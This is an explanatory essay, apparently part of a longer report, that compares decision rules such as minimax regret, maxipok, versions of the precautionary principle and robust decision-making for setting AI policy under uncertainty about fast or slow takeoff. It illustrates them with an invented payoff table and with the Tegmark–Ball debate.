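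A range also gives extreme proposals less influence on the choice. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that when people rank options by lowest expected value, adding or removing an option never changes the order of the others. When they rank by largest expected regret, it can. On these figures, though, including the shutdown of computing no longer changes the winner, because the hedge's largest expected regret is 50.8 and the halt's is 106.4.

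The approach can also handle the backfire column. Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners who cannot assign probabilities to scenarios may still be able to rank the scenarios by likelihood, for instance by requiring that an extreme variant of a scenario is no more likely than the scenario itself. Suppose the two kinds of fast takeoff together have a probability between 0.4% and 12%, and fast takeoff with backfire is no more likely than fast takeoff without it. The lowest expected values are then −32 for resilience-first, 22.2 for the hedge and −72.4 for the halt.

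The range for *p* still has to be justified, and cautious people can easily make it too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski illustrate this with an election poll from May 2024, in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the poll showed only that his support was between 0.7% and 99.4%. A range for *p* that relied on no assumptions would be just as wide, and the rule would then pick the halt, as maximin does. If the range had to include every serious expert's estimate, a single estimate above 58% could decide the policy, though Irving's 50% would be too low to do so.

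### Hurwicz's weights and Bostrom's maxipok

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a different compromise in 1951. His rule gives a weight α, between 0 and 1, to each option's best outcome and the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its worst. With α at 0 this is maximin, and with α at 1 the decision-maker considers only the best case. On the first two columns, the halt scores highest if α is below about 0.42, the hedge if α is between 0.42 and 0.985, and resilience-first if α is above that.

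These are the thresholds for *p* in reverse, because every policy does best in a slow takeoff and worst in a fast one. But α is harder to argue about, because it expresses an attitude to risk, while *p* is a belief about the world. Evidence could show that a government has *p* wrong, but it is difficult to imagine evidence that α should be 30% instead of 50%. With more than two states, the rule also ignores every outcome between a policy's best and worst.

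For decisions that affect humanity's survival, Bostrom proposes "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguishes it from maximin. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so extinction is the worst possible outcome of every option. Under maximin, people would therefore do whatever is best if extinction is imminent, which Bostrom says would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. Under maxipok, they would try to make extinction less likely.

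Applying maxipok therefore requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities, and a line between outcomes that are OK and outcomes that are not. If the line lies between −350 and −1000, the hedge and the halt are both certain to avoid catastrophe in the first two columns, so maxipok ranks them equally. If it lies between −300 and −350, only the halt is safe. If the backfire column is added and the line is at −900, only the hedge is safe. Bostrom can accept a rule that ignores differences among OK outcomes because he thinks those differences are tiny compared with the value of humanity's long-term future. A government that gives more weight to people alive now would want to count the 70 points they lose from a halt in a slow takeoff.

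## The precautionary principle and its versions

Environmental regulators have long had to act without reliable probabilities. For example, a new chemical might do serious and lasting damage, but nobody can say how likely that is. Their best-known answer is the precautionary principle, which has many versions that differ greatly in strength. German officials based environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the mid-1970s. Cass Sunstein (2003) reports in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that at least 14 international documents contain some version of the principle.

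### From Rio to Wingspread

Governments agreed on one of the mildest versions in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. A government that accepts Principle 15 can still weigh the costs of a measure and decide against it.

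In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which helped convene the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement covers any activity that threatens human health or the environment, even if the damage would be neither serious nor irreversible. The signatories held that people should take precautions before science has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. They also wanted an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

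Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from the law professor Richard Stewart:

- Non-preclusion: uncertainty about a substantial harm should not stop governments from regulating.
- Margin of safety: regulators should keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted bad effects.
- Best available technology: people whose activity might do substantial harm should have to use the best safety technology there is, unless they can show that the risk is negligible.
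- Prohibition: regulators should ban such an activity unless its supporters can show that the risk is negligible.

Sunstein accepts the mild versions of the principle. He calls them a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before acting. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps against global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem.

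### Three questions for any version

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), treats every version as a sentence with three blanks, for how bad a harm has to be, how much evidence there has to be for it, and what people should do in response. One way of filling them in is "if an activity might possibly cause irreversible harm, ban it". Another is "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, replace it with an alternative where feasible". For a fast takeoff, the blanks might look like this:

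| Version | How bad a harm | How much evidence | Response to a possible fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rio | Serious or irreversible | Less than full certainty | Stop using doubt as a reason to delay cost-effective measures, such as audits |
| Margin of safety | Any bad effect | Someone has found or predicted it | Cap AI capabilities well below the level where tests first show danger |
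| Best available technology | Substantial | An uncertain potential for harm | Make developers use the best known methods of containing and monitoring AI agents |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and leave developers to prove safety |
| Prohibition | Substantial | An uncertain potential for harm | Halt frontier training until developers show that the risk is negligible |

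Human extinction is severe enough harm for any version of the principle, but whether the evidence is strong enough is more contentious. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational programme at the University of Texas, doubts that the principle helps with AI, because experts disagree too strongly for the evidence to reach the required level. That is a fair objection to a version that demands an established mechanism, since sceptics still dispute the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff. It doesn't apply to the Rio version, which is meant for cases where experts disagree. If a version requires only a plausible possibility, the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps have both granted it, since neither claims to rule out a fast takeoff.

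The response that a version of the principle prescribes makes up most of the policy, and it need not be a ban. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify requiring disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Reporting duties and audits would fall about halfway up this scale.

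### How people use the principle on AI

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday and worry about present harms. Price points out that well-run institutions already adjust their standards to how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be the worst mistake, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss it.

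Price uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in 10 million flights.

The comparison is hard to apply because it is unclear what would count as a single flight. It could be each new model, each year of development or the whole takeoff, and the permitted risk depends heavily on which is chosen. Price's threshold is also for taking a risk seriously. Investigating a danger costs far less than halting an industry, so a probability high enough to justify an investigation may be much too low to justify a ban. His argument works well against *Nature*'s editors, who wanted to drop the subject, but it doesn't establish what a legislature should do next.

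The Statement on Superintelligence does propose a response, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories would lift it only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the statement on 22 October 2025 and reported more than 15,000 signatures by that evening. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) gives the one-sentence statement in full.

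These terms reverse the usual burden of proof, much as the Wingspread group did. Developers of superintelligence would have to convince both scientists and the public before the ban could end, and opponents would not have to show that the technology is dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denies that this is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. But the terms also require public consent, so the public could keep even a provably safe system off the market. In a poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

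*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Liron Shapira, is a debate on the Statement between the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, and Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wanted AI companies to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it, as drug companies must do for medicines. Under his plan, a law would not need to define superintelligence, because it would list the outcomes society refuses to accept, such as the overthrow of the government, and require developers to make a quantitative case that their systems won't cause them.

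Ball called this a pre-emptive regime based on the precautionary principle and made several objections. He said aviation regulators check thousands of specific claims about components rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash, and nobody can yet write such a list for a system as general as AI. He also expected that groups with something to lose would use the approval process to block harmless products, for example because a model might displace workers. He added that researchers may have to build large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, which would give a few approved groups a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

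The last objection is the most damaging to the Statement, because it suggests that a prohibition could prevent people from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Tegmark's drug analogy partly answers this objection, since regulators let companies test unapproved drugs under supervision. But the Statement prohibits development as well as sale.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the opposite default, "permissionless innovation", which is a general freedom to develop new AI capabilities without asking a regulator first (Thierer 2023, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*). He argues that precautionary rules keep some products from ever appearing and stop people from learning by trial and error, and that these losses are easy to overlook. He thinks regulation cut short this kind of learning in nuclear power and advanced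 aviation. He accepts precaution for particular uses that pose serious risks, such as pervasive police use of facial recognition. *The high price of regulating AI*, a 2025 article on the institute's website, summarises his view that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that narrower laws should deal with specific abuses.

Thierer has since applied the same view to American lawmaking. In 2025 he told a U.S. House subcommittee that overzealous European regulation and excessive state and local rules risked squeezing American AI developers from both sides. In his testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that September, he cited an article titled "Europe's Precautionary Principle Is Killing the Next Big Thing".

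In the debate, Tegmark argued that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Societies could invent cars first and add seat belts later, but governments don't let citizens buy hydrogen bombs and wait to see what harm results. Ball prefers to let courts deal with most harms after they occur, but he conceded that lawsuits don't help if everyone is dead, and that rare, enormous harms are a classic case for other kinds of policy. Thierer's test is safest for people who already expect a slow takeoff, because in a fast one a threat might become "concrete" only a few months before it was too late to respond.

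### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong form of the principle, which he takes to require regulation of any possible threat to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the costs. He argues that a regulator who applied it consistently would have to reject every option, including doing nothing, because regulation and inaction both create risks.

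A halt to frontier AI shows the problem. AI has already helped researchers design vaccines and predict protein structures, as Ethics Unwrapped points out, and under a halt people may die of diseases that a more capable model would have helped to cure. A halt could also hold back defences, such as tools that find software flaws before criminals do or detect an engineered disease early. These are risks to health and safety, so the strong principle rules out halting AI as well as letting it continue.

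The invented table gives the same result. Suppose a government rejects any policy that might lead to an outcome of −500 or worse. If it considers only the first two columns, it must reject resilience-first but may choose either the hedge or the halt. If it also allows for the possibility that restriction backfires, it must reject all three policies, because the hedge could end at −600 and the halt at −1200. With a threshold of −700, only the hedge is acceptable. The government can therefore avoid paralysis by changing the threshold, but the principle provides no basis for choosing one.

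Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Losses upset people more than missed gains do, so they give more attention to someone harmed by a new technology than to a patient who dies because one wasn't available. They also tend to neglect the side effects of regulation, and to focus on how bad an outcome would be while forgetting how unlikely it is.

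Mental habits can also make people too relaxed about risk. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, a later article by Sunstein, discusses the economist John Maynard Keynes's list of tricks people use when they cannot calculate probabilities. One is to assume that the future will resemble the present. Sunstein's example is someone who concludes that AI won't cause horrific harm because earlier technologies didn't. A government can't determine from psychology alone whether the fearful or the relaxed are mistaken.

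### Steel's test of consistency

Defenders of the principle have offered several replies to the objection that precautions can themselves be dangerous, and Steel finds most of them inadequate. One is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. This rules out far-fetched dangers, but the evidence that the precaution has dangerous side effects may be just as strong. Another is to consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation should consider the risk of infection but not the risk of drug-resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore a serious and plausible harm just because the precaution causes it. A third defence is that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to prevent it. But a government that passes a regulation is itself acting, so this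 argument would count against many precautions.

Steel's own solution is to make the precaution proportionate to the threat, which he spells out as two requirements. The first, consistency, is that a version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version can consistently recommend a preventive war in those circumstances, the principle cannot justify one. The second requirement, efficiency, is to choose the cheapest of the precautions that meet the first.

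In the table, a version that rejects any policy with a possible outcome of −500 or worse fails the consistency test, because it also rejects every precaution it might recommend. A government could switch to a version that requires some scientific evidence. If it had evidence for a fast takeoff but none that restriction would backfire, the hedge and the halt would both pass. The government would then choose the hedge on efficiency grounds, because the hedge loses 10 points in a slow takeoff, compared with 80 for the halt. It would choose the halt under this version only if it considered −350 unacceptable and −300 acceptable.

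Steel's method still leaves a lot of room for judgement, since governments can choose different consistent versions. He also rules out any version so demanding that scientific uncertainty always leads to delay. A government that insisted on proof of a fast takeoff before doing anything would break this rule. People who demand a halt because catastrophe is possible have the most difficulty with this method, since they have to explain why the possibility that a halt would backfire doesn't count.

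### Gardiner's conditions, applied to AI

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead restricted the principle to cases where maximin makes sense. In an example that Sunstein quotes, option A leads to either a gift of $100 or being shot, option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Choosing B seems obviously right, because the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

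Gardiner took his conditions from Rawls, who thought maximin was reasonable only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could end up with a hardly acceptable outcome under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. The debate between Tegmark and Ball supports him. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance that people would lose control at over 90% if companies could legally release superintelligence without any approval process like the one for drugs. But Sunstein also thinks complete ignorance is rare. A government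 that can say the risk lies between 1% and 5% knows something about it, and would be ignoring that knowledge if it used maximin.

The hardest condition for AI to meet is that there is **little to gain above the guaranteed minimum**. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In Jones's model, people accept a risk of extinction above 25% in exchange for a doubling of life expectancy, and someone who would take that gamble cares about gains above the minimum.

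Tegmark responds by narrowing the precaution. He argues that most of the benefits will come from controllable tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, and self-driving cars, which he expects could soon save more than a million lives a year. A government could allow these tools and prohibit only superintelligence, and he would be content to wait 20 years for a safe version. If he is right, people would give up little. Ball doubts that a law could separate such tools from superintelligence. He imagines a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and reasons about law better than any human. He sees nothing inherently dangerous in this system, though it would come close to the institute's definition of superintelligence.

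Gardiner's proposal, as Steel summarizes it, also includes the condition that the precaution *assures* catastrophe will be avoided. A halt cannot meet this condition if some developers can evade it. A government that gives up large benefits for such a halt is therefore not in the situation Gardiner had in mind.

**Unacceptable alternatives.** Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be unacceptable, so the dispute is about whether it could realistically happen. Ball says he has seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause it. The condition also counts against restricting AI if restriction could itself lead to unacceptable outcomes. Ball's nightmare scenario is that a small, unaccountable group controls AI and rules over a large underclass, and he thinks licensing makes that substantially more likely.

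The requirement that a threat be realistic keeps out far-fetched scenarios, but it brings probability back in, because calling a threat realistic is a rough judgement of how likely it is. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, and the political theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. Two bad examples don't discredit the principle, but they are a reason for caution in applying it to AI.

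In the table, Gardiner's conditions fit the move from resilience-first to the hedge, but not the move from the hedge to a halt. A government that makes the first move gives up 10 points in a slow takeoff and improves its worst case by 650, which is much like giving up $50 to avoid a bullet. The second move gives up 70 points and improves the worst case by only 50, and it would be hard to argue that the 70 points hardly matter but the 50 do.

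Steel also objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that rival rules lead to the same choice. If resilience-first and the hedge are the only options, maximin and minimax regret both select the hedge, as does expected value at any *p* above 1.5%. The restricted principle would be most useful when *p* might well be below 1.5%. Sunstein also notes that real policy disputes tend to involve precautions that cost a great deal.

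### Sunstein's versions for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, still supports a form of precaution. He proposes that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. The emergency powers in the hedged policy fit this description well. The government pays a small premium now to keep the power to act, and uses it only if the danger grows. The option is worthless if it expires before the warning arrives, as could happen in a takeoff lasting a few months. The open release of model weights also destroys part of the option.

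In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) recommends precautions against the worst case for catastrophes, and gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians put off precautions when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. And some catastrophes have no known probability.

His later article explains when the third reason justifies maximin. A regulator should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. The regulator can answer both questions without assigning probabilities. Suppose that, compared with a ban, a new technology would at best bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein thinks regulators could reasonably allow the technology if they can tolerate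 a $10 million loss.

Sunstein also considers a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spent whatever was needed to eliminate the first one, it might have nothing left for the others, or for lesser dangers that were almost certain to happen. Even so, his position is close to that of the people he criticised in 2003. Where catastrophe is a genuine possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, and he accepts that society may take too many precautions.

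### Which decision rule each version amounts to

Several versions amount to maximizing expected value with a deliberately cautious probability. One example is the margin of safety, if regulators apply it to their estimate of the risk. Suppose a government's best estimate of *p* is 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction, and it multiplies this by a safety factor. A factor of four is just enough to move it from resilience-first to the hedge. Justifying a halt would take a factor of more than 150, or nearly 20 if the government started from the AI experts' 3%. Even a very cautious government would therefore choose the hedge on these payoffs, unless it started from a high estimate.

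Price's argument is also an expected-value argument. The worse the catastrophe, the lower the probability needed to justify a precaution. But that probability depends just as much on how much a government gives up by taking the precaution, which his slogan leaves out. If the hedge lowered the score in a slow takeoff by 100 points instead of 10, a government should adopt it only if *p* were above about 13%, even though the catastrophe would be just as bad. A limit of one in 10 million would make sense for the original hedge only if a fast takeoff under resilience-first scored about −100 million.

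*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons to be this cautious. People may dislike unknown odds, and so decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable, or they may think that worse outcomes deserve more attention. In the first two columns, both attitudes have the same effect as raising *p*, since every policy does worst in a fast takeoff. If researchers measured *p* precisely, only the second reason would remain.

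Gardiner's version is maximin with restrictions on when to use it. The prohibitory version resembles maximin but is cruder, because it depends only on the worst outcome of the new activity, not on those of the alternatives. With only the first two columns, both rules lead to a halt. When the backfire column is included, maximin leads to the hedge, but the prohibitory version still leads to a halt, even though the halt now has the worst possible outcome of the three options.

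The Rio and Wingspread texts and the Statement on Superintelligence do not rank policies. Rio only rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay. The other two also assign the burden of proof, and under deep uncertainty whoever bears that burden will probably lose. Scientists who cannot agree on a model or on probabilities are unlikely to reach a "broad scientific consensus" about safety, and Thierer's opponents are just as unlikely to show that a fast takeoff is a concrete, near-term threat.

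A burden of proof becomes a decision rule only when someone adds a standard of proof. If developers had to show that a fast takeoff was impossible, the result on the first two columns would be the same as under maximin, and the halt would continue indefinitely. If they only had to show that *p* was below 58%, the government would replace the halt with the hedge at the same point as a government that maximised expected value. Tegmark mentioned a possible model for this standard in the debate, saying that the builder of a nuclear reactor has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. The Statement contains no comparable figure, so two people could sign it and disagree about when to lift the ban.

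## Robust decision-making across many possible futures

In robust decision-making, analysts test each policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find out where it fails, and use what they learn to design a better one. Most of the effort goes into developing the table of policies and futures, whereas the rules compared so far all start with a finished table and choose a policy from it.

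Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed the method in the 1990s, after a long argument there about what computer models are good for. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged its combat modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers had two months before the fighting but declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. Lempert thinks the sceptics asked the wrong question, because a model that cannot predict a war may still help a navy decide which forces to send.

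### How the method works

Policy analysts usually try to agree on what is likely to happen before they look for the best response. Lempert instead starts with a policy and examines how it performs in each of the futures people expect. People who disagree about the future may still agree on a policy once they have seen these results.

Analysts start by framing the decision together with the people it affects. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, the opening article of a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the checklist that RAND researchers use for this. It has four parts:

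- uncertainties that the government does not control, such as how quickly AI could improve itself
- levers that it does control, such as audits or licences
- a model of how the uncertainties and levers together produce results
- measures of performance, such as lives lost or income gained

Each future is one combination of values for all the uncertainties. Analysts define a policy by choosing a setting for every policy lever. A computer then simulates every policy in every future. At this stage, analysts don't need to estimate how likely any of the futures is.

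The next step is to find what the failures have in common. Helgeson describes how David Groves and Lempert did this for the water supply of coastal southern California. They used a model with 16 uncertain inputs to compare the costs of 24 plans between 2000 and 2030 in 500 sampled futures. They started with the plan that did best under the state's own demand projections. They counted this plan as failing in any future where its cost exceeded another plan's by more than a set amount.

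An algorithm then searched for simple descriptions of the futures in which the plan failed, and Groves and Lempert chose two that depended on only 3 of the 16 inputs. The region builds more supply than it needs in "Soft Landing" and too little in "Rapid Growth". A water agency could therefore concentrate on population growth, how much water people save without being told to, and the cost of efficiency measures. But the descriptions are approximate. They covered 75% of the failures, and the plan still met the standard in 39% of the simulated futures that counted as Rapid Growth.

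Once analysts know how a policy fails, they can revise it, often by making it adaptive. Helgeson gives the example of a plan to expand Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. A new runway is certain to increase noise, so the plan should fund insulation from the start. The airline KLM might move its main hub to Paris, so the airport should attract other carriers as a hedge. Managers would also monitor emissions from planes using the airport and, if emissions rose by more than 10%, raise landing fees for the dirtier planes. The emergency powers in the hedged policy work the same way.

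Finally, analysts compare the trade-offs between the surviving policies. At this point they can bring probabilities back in by working out how likely a future would have to be for one policy to beat another. Decision-makers then judge whether it is that likely. If no policy looks good enough, the process starts again.

### A completed study of climate policy

In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert published a study of whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise cleaner technology. They compared a tax, a subsidy, both together, and neither. In their model, thousands of decisions by individual energy users determined how fast new technologies spread. Users learned about a technology from others who had tried it, and its cost could fall as more users adopted it.

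The model had 30 uncertain inputs. Robalino and Lempert kept only futures in which it reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous 50 years, and then searched for the most varied set of these. The resulting 1,611 futures all matched the past, but their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

Both the tax and the subsidy were adaptive. The tax rose every year but fell back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended when the technology had either captured enough of the market or clearly failed to.

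Doing nothing and using subsidies alone were consistently worse than using the tax alone or combining it with subsidies. The tax alone did best if climate change caused little damage and few obstacles slowed the spread of new technology. Otherwise, the combination did best. The combination had relatively small regret in the futures that favoured the tax alone, while the tax alone had relatively large regret in the others. Robalino and Lempert then used an algorithm to search for futures that would overturn this conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones.

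This recommendation is conditional. Anyone who expects even modest obstacles to new technology, or serious damage from climate change, has reason to prefer the combination, and anyone who still prefers the tax alone can see what they must believe to justify it. A similar result for AI would be useful to governments, because the two camps have a similar disagreement about how quickly a technology will spread and how much damage it will do.

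### Testing the policies in the table

The invented table has only three futures, but it is enough to show how the method works. These are the regrets when the backfire column is included:

| Policy | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Fast takeoff where restriction backfires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resilience-first | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Hedged | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Strict restriction | 80 | 0 | 700 |

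Suppose the government considers a policy acceptable if its regret is at most 100. The hedge passes in all three states. Resilience-first fails in an ordinary fast takeoff, and strict restriction fails if restriction backfires. Philosophers call this robust satisficing, because the government looks for a policy that meets a set standard across a wide range of futures rather than the best policy for any one of them.

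The hedge is the only policy that passes in every state at any limit from 100 to just under 700, so the government doesn't have to set the limit exactly right. But if it lowers the limit to 90, the hedge fails in the backfire state, and every policy passes in exactly two states. If it lowers the limit to 40, resilience-first still passes in two states, while the other policies pass in only one each. A government that counted passes would then choose resilience-first, even though that policy can fall 700 points short, because counting passes ignores how badly a policy fails.

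Robust satisficing can also turn into minimax regret. If a government requires a policy to meet the standard in every future and keeps tightening that standard until only one policy is left, that policy is always the one with the smallest maximum regret. The two approaches differ only if the government tolerates failure in some futures or uses the failures to improve its policies.

The second possibility is the main attraction of the method. If the hedge fails at 90, an analyst would look at the cause, the government's possible misuse of its emergency powers. Suppose a revised hedge requires a court to approve their use and lets them lapse after 90 days. This makes misuse less damaging but slows the response to a real emergency. If the new payoffs are 90, −370 and −560, the regrets are 10, 70 and 60, and the revised hedge passes in every state.

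The revised hedge does 20 points worse than the original in an ordinary fast takeoff and 40 points better if restriction backfires. It therefore has the higher expected value whenever backfire is more than half as likely as an ordinary fast takeoff. Ministers can discuss that ratio without agreeing on how likely a fast takeoff is.

A standard based on regret has the same weakness as minimax regret, because an option that nobody would choose can affect the result. If the total shutdown of computing is one of the options, the original hedge fails even the standard of 100. The government could avoid this with an absolute standard, such as "never worse than −600", which the hedge just meets. It would then have to decide how bad an outcome it can accept, which the precautionary principle also left open.

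### Narayanan and Kapoor's own test of robustness

Narayanan and Kapoor use a simpler version of the same idea in *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They sort the policies they recommend for resilience into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets. This would also help society to withstand shocks that have nothing to do with AI.
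- Building the capacity to govern AI, through research on its risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, and international cooperation.
- Strengthening defences directly, with early-warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reports of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading out AI and the power to regulate it, by promoting competition (including through open model releases), making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

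They call the first three groups "no regret", which is slightly too strong because a no-regret policy would have to be the best available in every state. Audits that lose 10 points in a slow takeoff, for example, are a low-regret policy. The third group also includes encouraging defenders to adopt AI quickly, which would put AI systems in charge of the software that protects everything else. This is risky if those systems turn out to be misaligned. But most of these measures would plausibly help whether takeoff is fast or slow, and the two camps' joint essay endorses many of them.

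Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the fourth group of policies because they think AI is a normal technology, but they grant that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. If their assumption is wrong, the policies may do serious harm, so the group fails their test as they state it.

They could reply that a policy that allows for changing course can be robust even if its first step is not. This is true of steps a government can undo, such as having several regulators or subsidising competition. It is true of open releases only if the warning sign appears before the dangerous model comes out.

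The fourth group should therefore be split. Competition policy and multiple regulators come much closer to passing the test than open releases do, and a government could adopt them while holding releases to a stricter standard. For example, it could let a company publish a model's weights only after a period of supervised use. Some risk would remain, because people can retrain an open model to do things it could not do during that period.

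Nonproliferation also fails the test, since it would do harm if AI turned out to be normal.

### What researchers have done for AI

No published study appears to have applied all the steps of robust decision-making to AI policies. Several publications recommend the method or use its vocabulary, and a few build other kinds of models.

The Effective Altruism Forum series comes closest to a plan for such a study. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* says that deep uncertainty makes reasoning with expected utility "virtually useless". The invented table suggests this is an exaggeration, since the hedge has the highest expected value across a wide range of probabilities. The article's objection to combining values such as equality, safety and freedom into a single score before the analysis begins is stronger, because a single score hides disagreements that politicians ought to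 settle.

The series then outlines a model in which simulated developers, regulators and members of the public respond to each other. The uncertain inputs might include the number of secret AI laboratories and the computing power needed to run AGI. The policy levers might include licences and monitoring of the chip supply. An algorithm would look for policies that cannot do better on one measure without doing worse on another, and analysts would then test these policies in tens of thousands of futures. Nobody has built this model, so there are no results to report.

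Lempert has worked on AI governance himself, using a different method. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) reports on a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They read two stories set in 2045, in which AI had helped people to flourish, and three case studies about earlier technologies. They then worked backwards from each future to the decisions that might have led to it.

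The participants discussed how to make regulation more flexible and how to deal with monopolies in AI. The workshop involved no simulations, and the organisers deliberately set aside existential risk. Everyone started from a future in which things had gone well, which is close to the opposite of a stress test. Lempert and colleagues present the workshop as a pilot and suggest that future ones use more detailed scenarios, backed by data.

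In the more general paper *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that experts often undermine trust when they base their advice on predictions. He would rather have them explore several models with the public and decision-makers. He argues for the method without applying it.

RAND's more recent papers share the goal of finding policies that work in many futures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They argue by analogy rather than simulation, citing the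 Cold War, when the superpowers found ways to make their nuclear rivalry more stable.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could also be a competitive advantage. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, so what matters is how much of the benefit remains after subtracting the damage they cause. He describes four futures, from one with occasional small accidents to one where the damage far exceeds the benefits. He also charts two competitors, one that gets advanced AI first and one that gets it later but loses 5% less to accidents. In the two middle futures, the latecomer eventually overtakes the leader.

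The chart illustrates an argument but does not test it, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose AI brings each competitor benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 98. The leader keeps 2 a year and the latecomer 6.9, so a five-year head start disappears about two years after the latecomer begins. But if accidents cost the leader only 50, the latecomer needs about a century to catch up. If they cost the leader more than about 105, both competitors lose money every year. An analyst using robust decision-making would vary the costs, the benefits and the head start together, and report the combinations in which resilience leaves a competitor better off.

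Jackson also limits his four futures to outcomes short of human extinction. That is reasonable for a paper about competition, but his argument therefore doesn't address the column of the table where resilience-first does worst.

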